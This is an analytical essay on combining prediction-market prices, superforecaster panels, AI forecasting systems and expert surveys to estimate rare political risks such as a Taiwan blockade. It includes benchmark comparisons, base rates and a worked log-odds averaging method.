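The best recent comparison of superforecasters with prices comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered 90 questions taken from forecasting platforms such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. On the 57 questions that had settled by August 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the platforms' own prices and forecasts (lower is better) (Dominus, *The Copier Line*, 2026).

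The superforecasters had seen an earlier market price, taken ten days before their forecasts were due. One of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. So the result is evidence that superforecasters can improve on a price they have seen, but not of how they would do without it. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354.

If the price on Manifold is 20% and a panel that has seen it forecasts 15%, the panel's forecast already includes some of the market's information, so averaging the two would count that information twice. A planner who wants a separate opinion should ask the panel for its forecast before mentioning the price.

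Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts made the day before the midterms for 16 races. Good Judgment, which grew out of the tournament project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, reported an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. Good Judgment assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count wasn't finished, but the superforecasters would have beaten Polymarket even if the Republican had won.

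Four races account for about four-fifths of the difference:

| Race | Superforecasters' chance of a Democratic win | Polymarket's chance | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | Democrat |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | Democrat |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | Democrat |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | Democrat |

In all four races, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did. A national swing towards the Republicans could have reversed several of these results at once, so this is closer to one success than to four. Still, Polymarket's election markets have far more traders and money than any small market on Manifold, yet there was no sign that the superforecasters did worse than Polymarket.

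### Unlikely events and distant ones

None of these comparisons helps much with an event that has a 2% chance of happening by 2030. The randomised experiment covered 261 events of all kinds, and ForecastBench has scored superforecasters on only 57 market questions, fewer than the 500 or so needed to check a price of 5%.

The questions that have settled are also the wrong ones for this purpose. Two years after the superforecasters gave their answers, 33 of the 90 market questions were still open, and these are the long-dated ones a strategist would most like to see scored. Dominus found that forecasters on ForecastBench generally did best against the price when it was close to 50%. A price already near zero leaves less room for improvement, at least as measured by the Brier score.

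One good reason to expect polls to do better than markets at very low probabilities is that someone who thinks 5% should be 1% can enter 1% in a poll without staking anything. This could help explain why Metaculus's probability of an American civil war was so much lower than Manifold's.

A poll that uses the Brier score gives forecasters little reason to work out whether a probability is 1% or 5%. Forecasters who want to rank well will spend their time on questions near 50%, where they can gain more. A planner who commissions forecasts of rare events should therefore use the logarithmic score or pay for the research directly.

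Recalibration is another risk. The power of 1.5 that turned 15% into 7% in the earlier example would turn 5% into 1.2%. That may be right for a question about whether a minister will resign by June, but quite wrong for one about whether a president will cancel an election. Nobody has enough settled questions like the second to choose the power properly. Planners who hire a panel should ask for the individual forecasts as well as the combined number, so they can see how much the formula contributed to a very low figure.

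### The drawbacks of hiring a panel

Having a team of superforecasters research a question costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Before they start, the client has to agree with them on exactly what the question means. As a result, only a few institutions do it, and only for a few important questions. A strategist with thirty scenarios will probably have to rely on market prices, or nothing, for most of them.

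The forecast can also go out of date. A panel that finished in March won't have considered a bill introduced in Congress in May unless somebody pays it to look again. Superforecasters can react quickly when they are following a question. A week before the Senate elections, they had the Democrat in Kansas at 52%, while Polymarket was at 38% and took several more days to reach 53%. A small Manifold market may also react slowly to news if its traders have lost interest.

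The complaint that superforecasters lean towards the status quo is harder to judge. They usually start from how often an event has happened in the past, and most political alarms do come to nothing, as did the fear that the midterms would not go ahead. But this method tends to give low probabilities to anything new, such as the nationalisation of an AI laboratory. The chance of that may depend on how powerful AI becomes, and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Their low probability for such an event therefore deserves less trust than their low probability for a war between two countries that have long avoided one.

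Superforecasters do give reasons for their forecasts, whereas a market price comes with none. If a panel puts the chance of a blockade at 3% because it expects China to avoid damaging its own trade, a planner can check that assumption and watch for signs that it is failing. Someone who only looks up the probability also misses the benefit of the forecasting process. Harford argues that this process is often worth as much as the number, because it makes experts and decision-makers think about the future in a structured way.

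### AI forecasters catch up

Several companies now sell AI forecasting systems. A typical one breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several language models. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This was four months earlier than the central estimate for parity in the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

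ForecastBench turns Brier scores into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In October, Harford gave the overall scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 50. Someone who always gave the actual outcome a 68.9% probability would match the superforecasters' score, so even the best forecasters are far from perfect.

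Half of ForecastBench's questions come from databases, for instance on share prices or the number of violent incidents in a country. AI systems have an advantage there because they can process a lot of data quickly. The questions taken from prediction platforms are closer to a strategist's. On these, Dominus gives the following scores for August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
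| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copied the price they were shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own basic AI models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

The basic models were almost useless without the market price, and even with it they were less accurate than the price alone. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were clearly less accurate than the price. None was clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests, which is necessary because some of the 527 will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the price when tested on their own. Testing them separately is reasonable because other people had singled them out in advance.

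The comparison between superforecasters and AI systems is weaker than it looks, because the superforecasters answered in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores stay fixed. In April, superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Their score has since dropped by almost five points, even though none of their forecasts changed, because the questions used to set the scale became harder. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

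Metaculus has run a fairer test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. A score below zero means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
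| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the professionals gave it. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the gap had practically disappeared by that summer, though professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten, so with bots as with people, averaging a few good forecasters works better than averaging a large crowd.

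Metaculus found that in the spring, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and slightly worse on yes-or-no questions. Most questions about political risks are yes-or-no, but the samples were too small to conclude much from the difference. All the questions settled within about five months.

Speed explains much of the bots' success. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do a week of research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from the Ethiopian election board. Human forecasters would usually have to rely on judgement in such a case, because the research would take too long.

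AI forecasts are also cheap. Scott Alexander asked an AI system from the company FutureSearch for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and came out at 7%. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. At that price, a strategist can get a forecast for every scenario on the list and rerun each one whenever there is news.

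However, agreement between an AI system and a market may mean very little. On ForecastBench, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that searches the web can find the Manifold price even if the planner leaves it out of the question. Telling the system to ignore market prices helps, as does checking its sources for them afterwards. AI forecasts can also influence market prices, because people now use AI systems to trade. One founder told Alexander that their system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

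AI systems are also less reliable at conditional forecasts, which are some of the most important in planning. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute think the systems have improved since but are still behind top superforecasters. A planner who asks how a government takeover of a laboratory would change the chance of war should therefore trust an AI system's answer less than its plain forecast of a takeover.

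AI forecasters may also share the superforecasters' lean towards the status quo. Metaculus's standard instructions to its own bots say that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". When Alexander asked for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Manifold's 6% was for a looser agreement, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with these estimates. But the two systems differ by about a factor of two on an event that would transform AI policy, and their good results on five-month questions don't show which is closer.

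Better evidence on politics may come from Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, collected forecasts of US political events from three AI systems and published them beside Metaculus's. As the questions resolve, anyone will be able to compare how accurate the forecasts were on the same events and read each system's reasons.

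## What do subject experts add?

Subject experts can explain why an event might happen and what would make it more likely, which a market price can't do. Their probability estimates deserve more caution than their explanations. Political experts have a weak forecasting record and often overstate the dangers they study. AI experts have underestimated AI progress, though by less than superforecasters did. Some risks call for both kinds of expert, since a China scholar may have no idea how soon AI could determine the outcome of a war, and an AI researcher may know little about how Beijing would decide to start one.

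### Tetlock's study of political experts

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock began collecting the predictions that became his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* that he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. By 2003 he had 82,361 of their forecasts.

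Each question offered three possible outcomes. In Collins's example from *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a government could lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts divided 10 points among the outcomes, and Tetlock compared their answers with those of an imaginary chimp that gives each outcome one chance in three. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, yet they barely beat the chimp. They did no better in their own field than outside it. Assuming that recent trends would continue produced better forecasts than the experts did, and statistical models did much better still.

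A group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, but well-informed people from other fields did about as well as the experts. A planner who already has a well-read analyst on the team therefore can't expect a much more accurate estimate from a specialist.

Tetlock called forecasters who interpret events through one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who combine many ideas "foxes". Foxes were more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more readily. When events surprised them, foxes moved their forecasts about 59% as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19%. If the news should have raised a forecast from 20% to 50%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 38% and a typical hedgehog at 26%. An expert's probability can therefore be out of date even when the expert has read the news.

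The economist Bryan Caplan objects in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock left out questions the experts would have found too easy, so the study tested them on matters they disagree about rather than those where they have reached a consensus. Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* adds that the answer options already ruled out absurd outcomes, so random guessing did better than it should have.

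Both points are fair, but neither helps a planner much. Whether China will blockade Taiwan is the kind of contested question that Tetlock asked, and the format doesn't explain why experts did worse than a simple trend extrapolation. Collins also suggests that the experts did badly because they answered quickly and had nothing at stake. But if their knowledge helped them forecast, even their quick answers should have been better in their own fields than outside them.

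Defenders of hedgehogs have a stronger case on conditional forecasts. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) reports the argument that hedgehogs do especially well on questions such as how much the economy would grow after a big stimulus. Planners ask similar questions, such as how China would respond if Washington nationalised an AI laboratory. Tetlock and a co-author reply in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), also in Cato Unbound, that his book and a later symposium had already considered the usual defences. Conditional forecasts are hard to score, though, because many of the conditions never come about.

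### Where expertise helped

Tetlock himself thinks people exaggerate how badly the experts did. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues returned to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could score fully until 2022. The forecasters had judged how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged how likely borders were to change through force, negotiation or secession.

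| Topic | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Specialists' skill | Others' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The skill scores are calculated from the Brier scores and base rates in the study. Specialists on nuclear weapons had about twice the skill of other forecasters, while specialists on borders had no advantage. This may be because a bomb takes years to build and leaves evidence that a specialist can interpret, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Preparations for landing an army on Taiwan would also be visible, but a president's decision to suspend an election might not be.

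The nuclear result depends on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and on 15 specialists across both years. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The study can't show whether specialists can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, the distinction a planner most needs when assessing the risk of a coup.

### Base rates and statistical models

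Since simple rules beat most of Tetlock's experts, it makes sense to start from a base rate and then ask an expert how to adjust it. Taiwan was on the 2023 study's list of 40 possible border changes and secessions, nine of which happened within 25 years. If the risk is constant, that gives a base rate of about 1% a year, or just under 4% over the 3.7 years that Manifold's longer invasion market had left in April 2026, when its price was 35%.

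The two events differ, because a failed invasion would settle the market as YES without changing any border, and the nine cases include secessions such as Sudan's. A specialist might also argue that Taiwan is more like Ukraine and Georgia, two of the nine, than Japan's dispute with Russia, where the border has not moved. That could justify an estimate well above 4%, but someone who believes 35% should be able to explain why Taiwan is about nine times as dangerous as the average case on the list.

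The choice of cases can greatly change a base rate. Tetlock and colleagues limited their nuclear questions to countries that might plausibly build a bomb. Of the 21 candidates they asked about in 1988, three (14%) later declared themselves nuclear powers. Those same three would be 1.5% of all 200 or so countries. Both figures are correct, but only the first is useful to someone worried about a country that already has a weapons programme.

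Statistical models choose comparable cases more systematically. A model of coups or civil wars estimates a country's risk from the records of countries with similar incomes, governments and histories of violence. This gives a useful starting point where coups or wars are common, though a busy market may still do better, as Decker found with ViEWS. There are few comparable cases for a coup in the United States and no close precedent for the nationalisation of an AI laboratory, so an estimate near zero for either would mostly reflect missing data.

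### What surveys on Taiwan measure

Surveys of China experts seldom ask for a probability. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, polled 64 former officials, analysts and academics for *Survey Results* (2022). Three years later, Lin, Hart and colleagues polled 79 former officials and China experts for CSIS's *Surveying the Experts* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* covers a broader group of 447 strategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries.

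| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, August–September 2022 | Is a Chinese invasion possible in the next ten years? | 63% said it was |
| Lin and colleagues, December 2025 | Is the risk of a US-China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years higher than a year ago? | 41% higher, 35% unchanged, 24% lower |
| Atlantic Council, November–December 2025 | Will China try to take Taiwan by force within ten years? | 70% agreed, including 21% who strongly agreed |

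The 70% is the share of respondents who agreed, not the chance of an attack. If those who agreed put the chance at 55% on average and everyone else put it at 5%, the average forecast would be 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 5 = 40%. If the two groups instead put it at 90% and 40%, the average would be 75%. Both averages are consistent with the survey result. Spread over ten years, they imply a risk of about 5% and 13% a year.

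The trend is a little more informative. Agreement rose from 50% to 65% and then 70% over three annual Atlantic Council surveys, and more of the CSIS experts thought the risk was rising than falling. But a rise in agreement doesn't show how much anyone's probability rose. Many people may have moved only from 45% to 55%, or different people may have answered.

Small changes in wording also produce very different headlines. The Hill's *Crisis in the Taiwan Strait likely in 2024, experts say* reported that 68% of American experts and 58% of Taiwanese experts in another CSIS survey thought such a crisis was likely that year. Radio Free Asia covered the same survey under the headline *China unlikely to invade Taiwan in next 5 years*. The two reports are consistent because a crisis can stop far short of an invasion.

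A question gets a more usable answer when it has a deadline and a checkable outcome. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a December 2025 crowd forecast of a 1% chance of an invasion, blockade or attack on Taiwan's main island within six months. That is about 2% a year, while Manifold's price for an invasion alone implied 11%. The risk may grow later in the decade, but only a large increase would reconcile the two figures.

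### Political scientists on American democracy

The experts at Bright Line Watch do give probabilities, and enough of the events have been decided to score their forecasts. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked the forecasts for 69 events that would be bad for American democracy, such as election disputes escalating into violence that kills more than 10 people. On average, 254 experts forecast each event. Their average probability was 45%, but only 22% of the events happened. The gap was wider in the October 2024 survey, where the average probability was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

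Little then tried two improvements. One was to take the median of all the experts' forecasts, and the other was to correct for their past pessimism. The skill scores below are measured against the 22% base rate, which has a Brier score of about 0.172:

| Forecast | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 | 0.01 |
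| Median of the experts, corrected | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Without the correction, even the median was no better than the base rate. With it, the experts showed skill, so they could tell likely events from unlikely ones even though their probabilities were too high. Only one of the 40 events they put below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 they put above 75% did. The 0.42 probably overstates their skill, because Little seems to have fitted the correction to the same 69 events. Many of the events also depended on the same election or president.

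Little's correction is largest in the middle of the scale, where it lowers a median forecast of 50% to 14% and one of 70% to 41%. Individual experts' forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, and those events happened 3% of the time. That happens to match the cut from 5% to 3% suggested earlier for political prices on the exchanges, so agreement between an expert and a market at 5% isn't proof that 5% is right.

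Expertise in the right subfield helped. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and most accurate of the political scientists, though they still overstated the chance of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Respondents from outside the main subfields did worst, only slightly better than answering 50% every time.

Little had earlier argued, with a co-author, that growing pessimism among experts might explain some of the apparent global decline of democracy. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for this bias in 19 Bright Line Watch surveys and found no sign of it. But they studied ratings of how democratic the United States is now, and experts could rate the present fairly and still make forecasts that are too pessimistic.

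The newest survey asks about a risk much closer to an AI strategist's concerns. For Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 political scientists stated probabilities for four descriptions of the American political system in 2032:

| Description | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on those in power | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 41% |
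| Unfair, tilted elections and weak checks | 27% |
| Those in power can't be voted out and face no real checks | 8% |

Given the experts' record, the 8% is more likely too high than too low. It is also an average, which a minority with high estimates can raise. If 80% of the experts said 2% and the rest said 32%, the average would still be 8%.

### How AI experts compare with superforecasters

Political scientists expected too much change, whereas both experts and superforecasters have expected too little change in AI. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four stages, they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

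By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, and AI did better than expected on all of them. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
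| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in AI models drove all four, so their combined weight is much closer to that of a single result.

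Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, and AI did.

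Individual forecasters from both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Extrapolating the trend even did about as well as the groups' median forecasts. A planner who wants to know how capable AI will be in a year should therefore look at the trend before asking anyone for a forecast.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts about AI and found something similar. Superforecasters were the furthest off, and AI experts did better but still underestimated how fast AI would progress.

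Participants who scored better on short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential risks than the others, so a planner can't use the Olympiad scores to choose between two people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

### The gap has narrowed

The institute now surveys AI experts every month, alongside superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. Given the panel's forecasts, a planner can no longer assume superforecasters are the more cautious group on AI.

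Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panellists rated how much AI would change society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is the technology of a decade and level 8 the technology of a century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

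On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. The median superforecaster on the panel predicted that AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Both groups also expected AI to reach tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. Superforecasters' timelines may therefore still be too long, even though they have shortened.

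Some of the panel's questions need careful reading. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform most professionals at non-physical work, is 2050. But the panel defined its arrival as when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists, so the date is a forecast of the panel's own opinion. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its account of an earlier, similarly worded question.

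The panel also forecasts political events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but a planner worried about government control of AI would probably have cared about it as much as a restriction on a first release.

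### Splitting a risk into political and technical parts

Few people can judge both how fast AI will advance and how governments will react. A planner can get around this by asking AI researchers only about AI capabilities and political scientists only about political events, such as coups.

For a government takeover of an AI laboratory, the calculation might look like this:

chance of a takeover = chance of rapid AI progress × chance of a takeover if progress is rapid + chance of slower progress × chance of a takeover if it is slower

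Suppose AI experts and superforecasters put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 30%. Specialists in American politics put the chance of a takeover at 25% if progress is rapid and 5% if it isn't. The overall chance of a takeover is then 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5% = 11%. If new models persuade the AI experts and superforecasters to raise their 30% to 60%, the overall chance rises to 17%, even though the politics specialists haven't changed their estimates. A planner who had asked only for the overall chance wouldn't know which estimate to update.

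The institute already asks its panel some questions this way. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, both experts and superforecasters expect the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. Comparing the two forecasts shows how much the experts think AI matters. But the 25% is a political forecast by people who mostly study something else, and Little's results are a reason to check it with political scientists.

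Estimating how much AI adds to the risk of war over Taiwan takes one more step, because war could come without AI. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of giving the United States a lead that Beijing regards as intolerable, and that war is 15% likely in that case and 5% likely otherwise. The total risk of war is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%, but AI accounts for only 0.2 × (15 − 5) = 2 percentage points of it. Even this assumes that the lead itself raises the risk, rather than a wider crisis that tends to accompany it.

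It is not always obvious which kind of expert each part of a question needs. AI experts can estimate when one country might gain a decisive lead, but China's leaders will act on what they believe about AI, which may be wrong. A China scholar is better placed to judge whether those leaders would notice such a lead and whether they would fear it. Estimating how long an AI company could keep training new models without Taiwanese chips takes someone who knows the supply chain.

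Splitting a risk too finely can make forecasts worse. Collins describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the possibilities into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they averaged 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among the foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible once described. Scaling the probabilities back down to 1 didn't restore the lost accuracy, and the foxes ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Using two or three branches and also asking for the overall probability is safer. If the branches add up to something far from the overall probability, the estimates need to be reconsidered.

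### What experts give besides a number

A planner can learn what to watch from an expert's account of how an event would come about. An analysis from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2026) looks at two wars that China entered badly unprepared, in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962. Both times, its leaders saw an immediate threat to China's security. The analysis concludes that Xi will probably hold back in the coming years as long as Taiwan doesn't declare independence or test Beijing's other red lines. A planner who accepts this should pay more attention to Taiwanese politics than to the number of Chinese landing ships.

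Experts can also say whether a new development matters. Lin and colleagues asked experts about Xi's purges of dozens of senior military leaders. Only 13% thought the purges had done enough damage to prevent China from using significant force in the next two years, while 57% thought the impact was major but wouldn't prevent it. Without the experts' judgment, a trader might reasonably bet that an army in such disarray won't attack.

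Most importantly, an expert may know why a base rate no longer holds. No American government has suspended federal elections or taken over a leading AI laboratory, but that record comes from a time when AI had little military value. Someone who understands both the law and the technology can explain which obstacles to such actions remain. The explanation has to be specific enough to check, because an expert who relies on one big theory can always find a reason why this time is different.

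Even hedgehogs can be useful. Tschoegl, a former economic forecaster for a bank, noticed that clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes. He and Armstrong suggest consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then averaging their forecasts. People who sincerely hold an unusual view argue for it better than someone playing devil's advocate, so they are more likely to expose a danger that everyone else has missed.

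For rare events, one high forecast can pull that average above most of the others. If the four foxes put the chance of an invasion at 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, the optimist says 1% and the pessimist says 25%, the average is 7.3%, higher than five of the six forecasts. The median is 4.5%. A planner could use the median as the estimate and still prepare for the pessimist's scenario, especially if the pessimist can name an early warning sign that the others would also accept.

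## How should a strategist weigh the three sources?

A planner can combine a market price, a superforecasters' estimate and an experts' estimate into one probability in seven steps. Nobody has tested the whole method on rare political events, and several of its numbers rest on judgment. The last step, checking whether the price could change any decision, matters most because there is no need to debate a price that couldn't.

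### Steps 1 to 5: gather the estimates

A strategist should first define the event and the time horizon. Suppose a company that trains AI models wants to know the chance that, before 2029, China will blockade Taiwan and stop chip exports for at least 30 days. The company should write down this definition before looking at any forecasts, then convert them all to the same period. With rare events, a small mismatch in definitions can cause an error larger than the probability itself. If shorter stoppages are three times as likely as one lasting at least 30 days, a market that counts both will show four times the probability the company needs.

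The company should next estimate a base rate. Suppose disputes like this one have led to such a blockade about once every 100 years, which gives about 2% for the two years. The company should use this figure to check the other estimates but leave it out of the average, because superforecasters will usually have started from something like it. Even if no such blockade had happened in 50 years, a base rate of zero would be unsafe, because an event with a 2% chance each year has a 36% chance of not happening in that time.

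The third step is to screen the market by its number of traders, volume, recent activity and the cost of moving its price. The company should leave out a market that fails. A market with 25 traders and a price of 6% might pass, but passing doesn't show that its traders can tell a 2% risk from a 6% one.

Fourth, the company adjusts the price for known bias, here from 6% to 3%. Low prices on political events have mostly overstated the probability on real-money exchanges, but by very different amounts. Applying Le's results for prices more than a month before a market ends would cut 6% to 0.8% on Kalshi, but only to 4.9% on Polymarket. The correction is least reliable for prices below about 4%, where Polymarket's errors had no consistent direction.

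The fifth step is to ask superforecasters and experts for their estimates without showing them the price. Suppose the superforecasters' median is 2% and the experts' is 5%. People with a track record deserve preference, and a record doesn't take long to build. One of the researchers behind the prediction polls wrote in Scientific American that about twenty questions were enough to start giving better forecasters more weight. The record has to come from questions with less one-sided odds, because if all twenty were about events with a 2% chance, there would be a 67% chance that none happened, and whoever gave the lowest numbers would look best.

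### Step 6: average in log-odds

The sixth step is to convert each estimate to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The company multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products and turns the total, L, back into a probability with 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)). The weights here are illustrative.

| Source | Estimate | Log-odds | Weight | Weight × log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, adjusted | 3% | −3.476 | 0.2 | −0.695 |
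| Superforecasters | 2% | −3.892 | 0.5 | −1.946 |
| Experts | 5% | −2.944 | 0.3 | −0.883 |
| Combined | 2.9% | −3.524 | 1.0 | −3.524 |

Using the market's raw price of 6% gives a result of 3.3%. If the market is dropped and its weight is shared proportionally between the other two sources, the result is 2.8%.

Averaging in log-odds is better because an ordinary average barely changes when a low estimate gets much lower. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and so is that of 10% and 0.001%. In log-odds, the first pair averages about 1% and the second about 0.1%.

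*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, treats this sensitivity as a fault because one unreliable source with a tiny probability can drag the average down. It also argues that decisions depend on probabilities rather than log-odds. Another problem is that the averages for all possible outcomes may not add up to 100%. In the post's example, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The log-odds average for each outcome is 32.5%, so the three add up to about 97%.

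Commenters replied that log-odds averages have done better than ordinary ones on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. One also pointed out that an ordinary average has the opposite weakness. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten, the ordinary average is 1%.

The choice makes little difference in the company's case, because the ordinary weighted average is 3.1%. But if the superforecasters had said 0.1%, the log-odds average would be 0.6% and the ordinary average about 2%. Log-odds averaging is unsafe when one estimate is far below the others and nobody can explain why. In that case, the company should calculate both averages and find out the reasoning behind the low estimate before relying on either.

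### Should the average move closer to 0 or 1?

Many forecasting teams then recalibrate their average by pushing it towards 0 or 1, as the Good Judgment Project did with its polls. Forecasters call this extremizing, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging log-odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method. Extremizing makes sense when each forecaster has seen different evidence.

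*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows with an example about loans that shared evidence can reverse the argument. Two experts start by treating every default rate as equally likely, so both put the next borrower's chance of default at 50%. Each then looks at two past borrowers. One sees two defaults and says 75%, and the other sees one and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

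If the two experts looked at four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is 67%. If one borrower was in both samples, the experts saw only three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and the right answer is 60%. The average of their forecasts is too close to 50% in the first case and too far from it in the second. Superforecasters, China experts and Manifold traders have mostly read the same news about Taiwan, so their average may not need to be made more extreme.

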